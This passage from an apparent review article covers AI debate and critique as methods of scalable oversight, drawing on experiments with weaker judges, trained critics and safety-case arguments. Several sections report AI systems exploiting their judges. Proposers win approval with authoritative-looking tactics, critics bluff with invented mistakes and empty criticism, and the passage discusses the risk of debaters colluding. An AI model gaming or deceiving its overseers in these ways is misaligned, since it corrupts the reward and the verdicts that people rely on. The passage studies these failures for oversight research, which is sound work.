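Now suppose the judge can check specific objections, for example by running a booking that is supposed to break the calendar function. If the critic and the advocate both find real failing cases for the same 140 wrong answers, the judge reaches 940 correct verdicts with either. The advocate wastes more of the judge's time, because it also makes 860 objections that identify no real failure. But if its duty to object makes it search harder, and it finds 160 failing cases instead of 140, it is the better choice.

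When the judge can't check particulars, the free critic has a clear advantage, but that advantage depends on the critic being honest and competent. If the critic shares the proposer's blind spots or gains something by approving, it may object to far fewer than 70% of the wrong answers, and the judge would still find its approval reassuring.

### One critique compared with a full debate

Elasky and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether one critique is enough. They used 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote the solution, a copy of that model critiqued it, and a weaker model judged. The researchers told the critic that the review was collaborative. Both sides could win, but the critic would lose if it objected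 to a solution the judge accepted.

The judge worked under four conditions: direct review, open consultancy, a single critique, and a full debate with rebuttals. Open consultancy is a tougher comparison than consultancy where a coin toss decides the adviser's side, as the dispute over consultancy baselines showed. The table gives the gain in macro-F1 on a 100-point scale.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Full debate over open consultancy | One critique over direct review |
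|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01), but the differences in the bottom two could easily be due to chance. The size of the gain depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen judge did better in open consultancy, and the advantage of debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable, which puts the gains for the three successful pairings between about 7 and 16 points.

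Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. The critique was also cheaper, at about 2 cents per problem with the larger Qwen models, including judging, compared with about 6 cents for a full debate. These figures apply to judging finished answers, and rebuttals might still be useful in training.

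Most of the gain over open consultancy came from fewer false acceptances. As a share of all answers, these fell by 7.3 points for Qwen, 10.0 for Gemini and 9.2 for Opus, while false rejections changed by less than 3 points. But even after debate, the judges still accepted many wrong answers. The Qwen judge accepted roughly 61% of wrong answers in open consultancy and 33% after debate. The rate fell from about 49% to 22% for Gemini, and from about 70% to 47% for Opus.

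The Opus judge's results also show why a critic's freedom to agree can matter. Working alone, this judge rejected too many right answers, and these false rejections made up 21% of all answers. With one critique, they made up less than 1%. The judge's acceptance rate rose by 33 points for right answers and by 8.5 points for wrong ones. An advocate that objects to everything can't reduce false rejections in this way. The proposer's own defence reduced them almost as much, but it also increased false acceptances from 16.0% of all answers to 27.7%.

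Extra computation doesn't explain the results on code. In a preliminary test, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant, which wrote and defended a separate solution without seeing the first. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's macro-F1 rose by only 2.1 points, which could be chance (p = 0.24). With the smaller ones, it fell by 5.6 points (p = 0.003). A second consultant therefore can't replace a critic. But neither consultant examined the other's work, so the test doesn't show whether a critic needs to be hostile.

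In an earlier experiment by the same group on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, the judge's false acceptance rate was 90% with debate and 30% in direct review. The researchers blamed faulty tests, and their later review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task is to produce a series covering a range of dates with both ends included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but the test only passed code that gave nine. If a judge accepted correct code for that task, it would be recorded as a false acceptance. The explanation is plausible, and rerunning the debates on the corrected tasks would test it.

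### When the judge can use a critique

Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions that held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is alone, and the judge has to check what the critic says.

One programming problem shows both conditions. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of linked points, whose branch sizes add up to a requested total. Working alone, the Qwen judge ran the problem's examples and accepted the code. The critic pointed out that the code allowed totals too small to be possible. With three points the minimum is 5, but the code accepted 3. The judge then worked out the minimum itself, tried a new case that neither party had run, and rejected the solution.

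In one failed case, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong answer when its input was zero. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote in a table that the code had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The critic had supplied the kind of checkable fact that the calendar judge would need, but this judge didn't check it.

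Failures like this were common in that pairing. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Even when its verdict was right, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 82% of the time in open consultancy, but only 31% in full debates and 16% with a single critique. Qwen3-4B also checked less when a critic was present, so adding a critic can evidently make a weak judge check less. The successful judges checked at high rates in every format.

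The critics' verdicts help separate the two conditions. The next table, calculated from the published counts, shows what a judge could have learned just from hearing whether the critic agreed.

| Critic | Share of answers wrong | Chance of error after an objection | Chance of error after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 26% | 85% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 97% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 92% | 26% |
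| gpt-oss-120B | 32% | 83% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35% | 67% | 19% |

All five critics did better than the imaginary one in the earlier example, whose objection raised the chance of error only to 47%. The gpt-oss critic's objections were right 83% of the time, but they didn't help its judge, which did as well without them. Working alone, the judge was wrong on 16.7% of answers, while the critic was wrong on 20.3%.

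In the successful pairings, the judge was almost exactly as accurate as the critic. The Qwen critic's verdict was wrong on 10.7% of problems, and the judge that read its critique was wrong on 11.3%. Using the critic's verdict alone would have been at least as accurate. That would be fine for marking homework, but it is awkward for a method of supervising systems that people don't yet trust. The experiment gave the critic no reason to mislead. If the critic had one, the judge's checking would be the only protection, and these accuracy figures don't measure how well it would work.

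A critic also helps a stronger judge less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with the same 122B model that served as proposer and critic, debate's advantage over open consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt as well, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer significant (p = 0.12). The advantage shrank because the judge's score without a critic rose, while its score after debate hardly changed.

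Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers say. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the results can't show which failure matters more, or whether both are just signs of weaker models. No human checked a sample of the transcript reviews, although the fall from 82% to 16% is too large for a small labelling error to explain. Even so, it seems like sound practical advice to check whether a critic beats the judge on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong before relying on the critic.

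### A critic forbidden to concede

The research group Arcadia Alignment tested a critic with the opposite instructions. The critic's only job was to argue that the solution was wrong, and it was not allowed to concede. The group wanted to know what happens when a proposer tries hard to please the judge, and whether the critic must try equally hard to win.

The experiment imitated training by generating many attempts and selecting among them, a method called best-of-N. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each solution alongside each of its critiques and gave a probability that the solution was right. Selecting the solution the judge rated most likely to be right, out of 10 or 20, stands in for a proposer trained to persuade the judge. Selecting the critique that most lowered the judge's probability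 stands in for a critic trained to win. The experiment measured how often the selected solution was right, not how often the judge was right.

Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on grid puzzles, but on programming problems it produced solutions that the judge rated higher and that were correct less often. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, and on programming problems it countered the harm from selecting for the judge's ratings. A rebuttal from the proposer helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

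Selecting the most damaging critique made no detectable difference over using an ordinary one. Arcadia Alignment call this inconclusive, because 28 questions are too few to detect a small effect and the questions may not have been hard enough. In a follow-up posted with the results, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the harshest one added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The number of critiques seems to have mattered more than their harshness, which may explain why extra critiques can help without any contest.

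The critic objected to every solution, so the objection itself gave the judge no information, as with the advocate in the Bayes example. Its help had to come from what it wrote, and the transcripts are consistent with that. One problem was to find the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point of a tree, and the proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the sample case. A critique with no counterexample left the judge's probability at 0.59. In another critique, the critic tried a tree of three points in a row, with the walker starting in the middle. It stated that the right answer was 4 while the formula gave 6, and the judge's probability fell to zero.

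The formula was wrong, but the critic also gave the wrong average for that tree. The correct average is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and then four more on average to reach the other. The judge had to reply with a single word and no written reasoning, so it may have been persuaded by what looked like a counterexample without checking the arithmetic. It reached the right verdict based on a faulty argument, so a similar argument could have persuaded it to reject correct code.

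These experiments had no critic that was free to agree, so they can't show whether forbidding concessions helped or hurt. There is some reason to think it hurts. Sonnet ran without hidden reasoning to limit cost, so it often announced several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. Arcadia Alignment worried that the judge would by then distrust a true objection. In Elasky and colleagues' study, where critics could approve a solution, they objected to correct solutions in about 1% to 2% of all puzzle answers and 3% to 11% of all programming answers. The researchers think critics made fewer false objections on the puzzles because a false rule is hard to reconcile with several worked examples, whereas a false account of what some code does can convince a judge that isn't running it.

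### Whether the critic must be a different model

The simplest substitute for a critic is an instruction telling the judge to be suspicious, but it doesn't work reliably. Elasky and colleagues' original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example itself. Deleting these and related instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 by 8.5 points in direct review. When told to look for a failing example, the judge had sometimes made one up. For gpt-oss-20B, deleting the same instructions lowered the score by 6.9 points, perhaps partly because the judge then formatted its verdicts badly.

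A separate reading by the same model works better. In all of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the critic was a copy of the proposer, so the gains came from a model examining work it could have written itself. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems on the first try, but judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. When the same Qwen model filled all three roles, one critique still raised the judge's score over direct review, by 4.6 points with the original prompt and 5.7 with the simpler one (p ≤ 0.002). A critic evidently doesn't need more knowledge than the proposer, or even the judge, to be of some use.

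Self-critique has limits that a bigger model may not remove. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to both write and criticise summaries, so that the critic could draw on any information the writer had about its own mistakes. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. But the researchers found no clear sign that the ability to explain flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them. A model could sometimes detect a flaw without producing a critique that explained it, which is not much help to a judge who depends on checkable content.

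A copy can also repeat the proposer's mistake. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts and found that in 85% to 100% of the cases where a critic approved a wrong solution, the critic had adopted the proposer's reading of the problem and checked the solution against that reading instead of the original task. In the calendar example, a proposer might explain that two bookings clash when one starts or ends during the other. A critic that accepts this definition will check the code against it and find no error.

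A critic from another developer might not make the same mistake, but none of these pairings mixed model families, so they can't show whether it would. The nearest evidence comes from judges. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small open models as judges of answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. They then tried every panel of three from the top five judges, deciding by majority vote. The best panel, two Phi models and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone.

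If those three judges had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 97% of the time. They plainly did not. For a panel of *K* judges that each err at a rate ε, with a correlation ρ between their errors, the paper gives the variance of the panel's error as

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,[1+(K-1)\rho]$$

Adding judges steadily reduces the variance when ρ is 0, but has no effect when ρ is 1, because the bracket then equals *K* and cancels the division. These judges came from different families, but their errors were still not independent.

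Two features of the study limit how far this applies to critics. Its judges received the correct answer along with the answer they were judging, so they were comparing answers more than searching for hidden errors. Some of the shared mistakes may also come from the automatic marking, which Laddha and colleagues say can misread a small fraction of answers. When a mark is wrong, all the judges who were right would appear to have made the same mistake.

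### Panels that vote or discuss

Voting can cancel out errors that judges make independently, but it adds no new evidence. If all three members of a panel miss the enclosing booking, they unanimously accept the calendar function. A critic that points out the booking gives each of them a specific case to check.

Laddha and colleagues found that discussion among judges lowered accuracy in every configuration they tested, even though a judge who noticed the problem could tell the others. In this cooperative "multi-agent debate", three models gave separate verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. If they never became unanimous, the majority decided. The best group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, was right 87.04% of the time, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone. The best group of different models was right 84.52% of the time, 3.29 points below its strongest member.

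The researchers suggest that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the models little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a model that had been right. The AI panels in Carro and colleagues' study similarly gave way to the majority. A single critic can also pass on a confident mistake to a judge that doesn't check the critique. But the judge at least has a specific claim to test, while no member of a panel has the task of finding the failing case.

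## Training AI systems with and without an opponent

Nearly all experiments so far have tested judges on answers from systems that were not trained on those judges' verdicts. Once a system is trained on them, a judge's accuracy on the system's current answers becomes a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on later answers.

### How training wears out a judge

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the proposer's reward is the share of the judge's votes it wins. A right answer then earns 0.6 more, on average, than a wrong one, so training pushes the proposer to solve problems. But some wrong answers are more convincing than others. If the proposer finds a way of writing that gets the same judge to accept 85% of its wrong answers, a right answer earns only 0.05 more, and improving the style raises the reward almost as much as improving the mathematics.

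A critic that earns 1 − *r*, the share of the votes that the proposer loses, gains from exposing convincing wrong answers and from talking the judge out of right ones. These imaginary figures show how the two effects can combine:

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Proposer has learned to sway the judge | 90% | 85% | 0.05 |
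| Critic exposes most errors and spoils some right answers | 70% | 35% | 0.35 |
| Critic sways the judge against everything | 5% | 5% | 0 |

In the third row, the judge is too harsh, but the proposer still has a good reason to answer correctly. In the last row, right and wrong answers earn the same, so the critic has done as much damage as the persuasive proposer did.

Swaying a judge also seems to be easier to learn than mathematics. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues compared a model trained on known answers with one trained on a judge's verdicts. The model trained on known answers did much better on questions it had practised than on new ones. This gap was smaller for the model trained on verdicts, and the difference between the two models grew when the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on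 every question, so a trick learned on a few questions works on the rest, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. In a commentary on the study, they add that they suspect a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward will find and exploit its flaws, however intelligent that source is.

### Earlier training experiments

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain from training models to debate. The researchers trained a small Llama 3 model to argue about QuALITY stories, which the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, knew only through the debaters' quotations. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. Although the training never used the right answers, the judge became 4 percentage points more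 accurate as the debaters improved (p < 0.000001). When the researchers trained the model as a lone consultant, the judge accepted its case 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The consultant quoted about 70% fewer, though that estimate is noisy, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Debaters that did well with the judge used in training also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

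Arnesen and colleagues also separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of hearing them reply to each other. The judge was right 68% of the time after a single consultancy. Averaging its verdicts from two separate consultancies, one for each answer, raised this to 72%. Putting both consultants' speeches in one transcript, although neither had seen the other's, raised it to 75%. Debate, in which each side could answer the other, reached 77%. Most of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultancy came from hearing a case for each answer. One-round debates, which gave no chance to reply, did as well as two-round debates.

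Arnesen and colleagues think the last two points may come from training rather than from the replies. A consultant trains with no opponent to expose unsupported claims, so it can get away with making them. If so, an opponent improves the arguments a system learns to make, even if the judge gets little from the replies. But the researchers assigned the sides, so their experiment could not show whether an opponent makes a system choose better answers.

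In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used an adversary to train the judge. A model from the GPT-4 family played two roles on grade-school mathematics problems. In the "helpful" role, it received the highest reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, a much smaller model that acted as the judge. In the "sneaky" role, it received the highest reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. Before each new round, the researchers used known answers to train a new verifier on a mixture of solutions that included the latest from both roles.

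Over the rounds, the sneaky model needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, while the helpful model solved more problems. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful model's work. By contrast, training for correct answers alone eventually produced solutions that were correct but largely unintelligible. The helpful model was clearer but solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, and the researchers call the accuracy it lost a legibility tax.

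The sneaky model supplied difficult examples for training the verifier. It was not an opposing advocate, since it did not comment on anyone else's answer and the verifier saw one solution at a time. Two limits of the method matter for oversight. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky model could then predict the verifier's mistakes. Someone also has to know the right answers to teach the verifier which solutions are wrong.

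### A fixed judge and a critic that learns

An August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind provides the most direct evidence on whether an opponent helps when a system learns from a weaker judge. They removed the known answers from training and kept the judge fixed.

The proposer was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and each had one answer that a computer could check. The researchers used half of the questions for training and the other half for testing. The judge got 66.7% of the test questions right on its own. The proposer started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was scoring a stronger one for most of the training. The same would happen if developers used each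 generation of AI to train the next.

In the baseline, the judge saw only the proposer's solution and voted on whether the final answer was right. In the one-critique version, the judge also read a short comment from the critic, and the two players' rewards were *r* and 1 − *r*. In a third version, the proposer also wrote a rebuttal before the judge voted. One model played both proposer and critic, with different prompts, and learned from both roles. It could reason privately in either role, but the judge saw only what it chose to present. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy directly on the known answers to estimate how much there was to learn.

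| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Training on known answers beat training on the judge's verdicts by 4.67 points, and adding the critic recovered 2.11 of them:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

The percentage is imprecise because it is based on only three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one on known answers. If the run on known answers had peaked at 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same 2.11 points would be 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the critic raised the peak at 99.87%, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

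The results after the peak matter more than the two-point difference in accuracy. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient declined steadily. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training at that point. A method that keeps accuracy near its peak is useful to them even if that peak is only slightly higher.

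In the baseline transcripts, the judge yielded to the proposer, which learned to make its answers look authoritative and already approved. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the proposer's answers used one such tactic, which had nothing to do with mathematics. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody had altered the judge.

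One late baseline question concerns a boss who adds letters 1 to 9, in order, to a pile during the day, and a secretary who always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters in the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 was still to come and would be typed first. The order then depended only on which of the first seven letters remained, so it answered 2⁷, or 128, and called the derivation easy. The judge agreed. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others, and counting those cases gives 704. The missing cases are easy to check once someone points them out, as with the enclosing booking in the calendar example.

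A critic gave that kind of help in one debate run. The proposer had claimed a minimum value for an expression involving three positive numbers. In fewer than 100 words, the critic explained that no three positive numbers could produce that value, and the judge ruled against the solution.

### Which part of the opponent mattered

In preliminary runs with fixed critics, which did not learn alongside the proposer, Kenton and colleagues got results similar to the baseline or worse. They concluded that the two must train together. If they are right, having a critic check the proposer's answers is not enough in training. A fixed critic and a fixed judge form a single fixed source of reward, and a proposer can learn what the pair overlooks just as it does with a lone judge.

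Arcadia Alignment got a different result using best-of-N selection: an ordinary critic did about as well as one selected to win. The methods may explain the disagreement, because reinforcement learning lets the proposer develop a trick that works on every question. Best-of-N does not, as the group pointed out, since it only picks among answers the model would already write to one question. But Kenton and colleagues published no figures for their fixed critics, and "essential" is a strong word for a conclusion drawn from preliminary runs. A full training run comparing the same critic with and without learning would provide stronger evidence.

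The debates also used more computation than the baseline, which could explain some of the benefit. Arcadia Alignment tested this by allowing a lone proposer as much thinking as the longest debate had used. Debate still did better on programming problems and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on formal proofs. In the DeepMind study, training the baseline for longer would not have helped, because its accuracy was already falling.

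The critic's instructions made no lasting difference. With the "Honest Broker" prompt, which told it to confirm correct solutions, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. By then it behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. Both pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, and both quibbled over the wording of problems. The reward for objecting was evidently enough to produce this behavior, even when the prompt told the critic to be fair. Late in training, the critic's help therefore had to come from the content of its critiques, like that of the advocate in the Bayes example.

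In other runs, the researchers told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, but training overrode this instruction too. Accuracy started much lower than usual but rose to about the same peak, with or without a critic, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to earn votes than defending a mistake. As the researchers say, this is a mild test, because a system that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

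None of this shows that a critic must be rewarded for opposing the proposer rather than for leading the judge to the right verdict. DeepMind tried a version of the second reward, with known answers and a proposer that did not learn. The critic became reasonably good at telling right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task, but improved only slowly when it also had to convince the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, which would hold back an honest critic as well as a hostile one. Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than the baseline either.

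A critic rewarded for being right has worked elsewhere. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), one model learned to solve mathematics problems while a second learned to detect errors in each section of its solutions. With this training, one small solver scored 7.3 points higher on the 2024 edition of the same American examination than with strong standard training, and another scored 10 points higher. The solvers were also learning from known answers, so they had less to gain by persuading the critic of something false. No experiment here compares an accuracy reward with a 1 − *r* reward where a fallible judge is the only source of verdicts, so none shows whether a learning critic must also be an opponent.

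A rebuttal helped only when the judge was weak. With the ordinary judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from a rebuttal, much as Elasky and colleagues found that one critique was enough without training. The DeepMind researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, both the judge's reliability and the proposer's accuracy stayed highest with a rebuttal, lower with a critique alone, and lowest with neither. Training with the weak judge and a rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as training with the ordinary judge and one critique.

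The transcripts suggest a reason. With a weak judge, the critic took to bluffing by misquoting the solution and inventing mistakes, and the judge tended to believe it. When the proposer could answer, it blustered too, but the judge went back to discussing the mathematics. A judge seems to need someone to contest an objection mainly when it can't check the objection itself.

On this task, two attempts to protect the judge without an opponent failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, on the theory that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. The proposer learned to exploit this judge faster than the ordinary one. In the other, the proposer had to write in short numbered steps. This lowered its peak accuracy, and a rapid decline followed. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to hold up better than updating the judge during training, because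 the critic grows more capable along with the proposer, but they did not test updating the judge.

### When the critic fools the judge

The favourable results depended on limiting the length of the critic's responses. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every contest, because the judge tended to side with lengthy objections. The proposer's accuracy collapsed, as expected from the last row of the imaginary table. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, although at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and sometimes still dominated.

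Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer must write something that can withstand any attack. Some of that advantage is useful because it forces the proposer to be thorough. But a critic with only 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, and the errors that most need explaining are the ones a weak judge is least likely to find alone. Developers would notice a critic that wins nearly every time without knowing any right answers, but one that wins slightly too often would be harder to spot.

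The researchers tolerate a good deal of bad behaviour from the critic because they discard it after training and use only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. Kenton and colleagues say that a critic may lie without the method failing, provided the proposer learns to answer correctly. The researchers admit that their critics fell short of the ideal, since the critiques mixed real objections with text in capital letters and demands that the judge rule against the solution.

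Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment by another group, which shows that a proposer can improve even while the critic misleads the judge. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both roles on easier competition problems, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack its solutions with harsh, empty criticism, and the judge rejected more and more right answers. The proposer could still improve because it learns from differences in reward. If a judge accepts 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, most right answers go unrewarded, but the average reward is still 0.25 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one.

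The DeepMind researchers attribute the difference mainly to how much the models had left to learn. In the other experiment, the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and the judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones. They think this led the other group to handicap the model by cutting its reasoning short. Their own proposer and critic both had a lot left to learn. This explanation is plausible, since a critic with few real errors to find has more to gain from inventing them. But the two experiments also used different models and training methods, and DeepMind's critic behaved similarly when it could write at length, so the word limits may explain as much of the difference as the difficulty of the questions. Carro and colleagues, who discuss both studies but took part in neither, call debate a promising way to train models and the exploitation of judges an open problem.

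Another way to restrain the critic is to test its claims. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a specific requirement that an answer is likely to fail, an external validator checks whether it does, and both models learn from the outcome. In the calendar example, the critic would claim that the function misses a request for 9:00 to 12:00, and a computer would run that request. Bold type and a confident tone would not affect the result. This method keeps the opposing reward but removes persuasion, and it works only for claims that a validator can check. Many of the tasks for which developers want AI judges, such as assessing writing or research, involve few such claims.

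### What a safety argument needs besides an opponent

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sketched one for a system trained by debate and used inside an AI company to do research in an offline data centre. The safety case requires more than an opponent. Developers must also show that training brought both debaters close to their best play, including that neither avoided trying certain strategies so that training would never reinforce them. The rules must prevent wins by obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can feasibly locate. Human judgements must be free of large systematic errors, and small errors in the probabilities the debaters use must not change the final answer. Training must continue during use, because the system's behaviour could otherwise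 drift. Even then, the argument covers only low-stakes settings, where serious harm would take many bad actions. The team says that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that debaters explore enough strategies.

The DeepMind design, in which one model plays both parts, is also vulnerable because it requires both sides to play their best. If the two debaters already shared an aim contrary to the judge's, they could cooperate to fool the judge. To prevent this, Kenton and colleagues rely on initial models that do not collude and on rewards that give them no reason to start.

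Training may also fail to produce good play, even under rules that are good in theory. Proofs about debate mostly concern what a judge can certify when both sides already play well. The UK team had in mind a form of debate in which one side breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they matched the rewards carefully to the theory. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the general point that a debate may be able to certify an answer that training cannot teach a system to find.

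## How an opponent narrows what the judge must check

Proofs about debate assume that both sides play well. In these proofs, the opponent mainly helps by picking out the one place in a very long argument that the judge should check.

### Halving the dispute

Suppose the office calendar starts empty and a program works through 1,024 requests in order, each of which adds, moves or cancels a booking. The proposer states what the calendar looks like at the end. The judge can check how a single request changes the calendar, but doesn't have time to check all 1,024. If the proposer made one mistake, a judge who checks one request at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

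Now an opponent claims the final calendar is wrong. The proposer must state what the calendar looked like after request 512, and the opponent must say which half of the work contains the mistake. The proposer then gives the calendar at the midpoint of that half, the opponent chooses again, and so on.

If the proposer handled only request 700 wrongly, its stated calendar after request 512 is correct, so the opponent disputes requests 513 to 1,024. Its stated calendar after request 768 is wrong, so the opponent disputes requests 513 to 768. Each further round halves the disputed stretch, and after ten rounds in total only request 700 is left. The judge then has to check only whether applying that request to the calendar before it gives the calendar the proposer claims.

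Doubling the number of requests adds only one round, so a million requests take 20 rounds. If the proposer made no mistake, an opponent who objects anyway ends up at a request that the proposer handled correctly, and loses. Under these rules, an unfounded objection takes a little of the judge's time but doesn't make the judge less accurate.

The method also works for problems that aren't solved step by step. Irving and colleagues applied it to counting the prime numbers below a very large limit. The proposer gives a total for the whole range and for each half, and the opponent names a half whose total is wrong. They repeat this with that half until the range contains one number. The judge only checks that the halves add up to the total and tests whether the last number is prime.

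### One objection in place of all of them

Irving and colleagues described the gain using complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer questions in the class P. With one adviser who supplies a solution to check, it can answer questions in NP, such as whether a workable timetable exists.

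An opponent lets the judge settle a further kind of claim, that some proposal *x* survives every possible objection *y*:

$$\exists x\ \forall y\quad H(q, x, y) = 1$$

The judge can't check every objection to a proposal. But if an opponent raises the most damaging one and the proposal survives, it would have survived all the others. A lone adviser defending its own proposal has no reason to raise that objection.

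Further turns add further layers, such as an objection that survives every reply. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge who gets the right answer when both sides play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on turns. Theorists widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

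By this argument, extra turns let the judge settle harder questions, but rebuttals rarely helped in the experiments. Both can be true if most errors in those experiments were like the calendar bug, which a capable judge can confirm as soon as a critic points it out. Irving and colleagues also called their results analogies and did not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Steps that need human judgement

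Unlike updating a calendar, many steps in a real argument require human judgement, such as deciding whether a contract clause is clear or a study is flawed. Theorists represent this judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the parties can query but not inspect.

Halving still works with an oracle, because nobody needs to know how the oracle reaches its answers. The debaters narrow the dispute to one question, and the judge asks the oracle that question.

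A classical theorem removes the need for an opponent, but only when the whole computation can be written as algebra. The theorem, IP = PSPACE, was proved by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. It establishes that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE and has almost no chance of passing off a false one. The proof turns the computation into algebra, which the judge tests at random points, but nobody can write out a person's judgement as an equation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem is false when the computation can consult an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) describe adding a second, competing prover as the way to recover the result in *How to Avoid Debate*, although they also show that one prover can be enough for some restricted kinds of computation.

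### An opponent who can stop the argument

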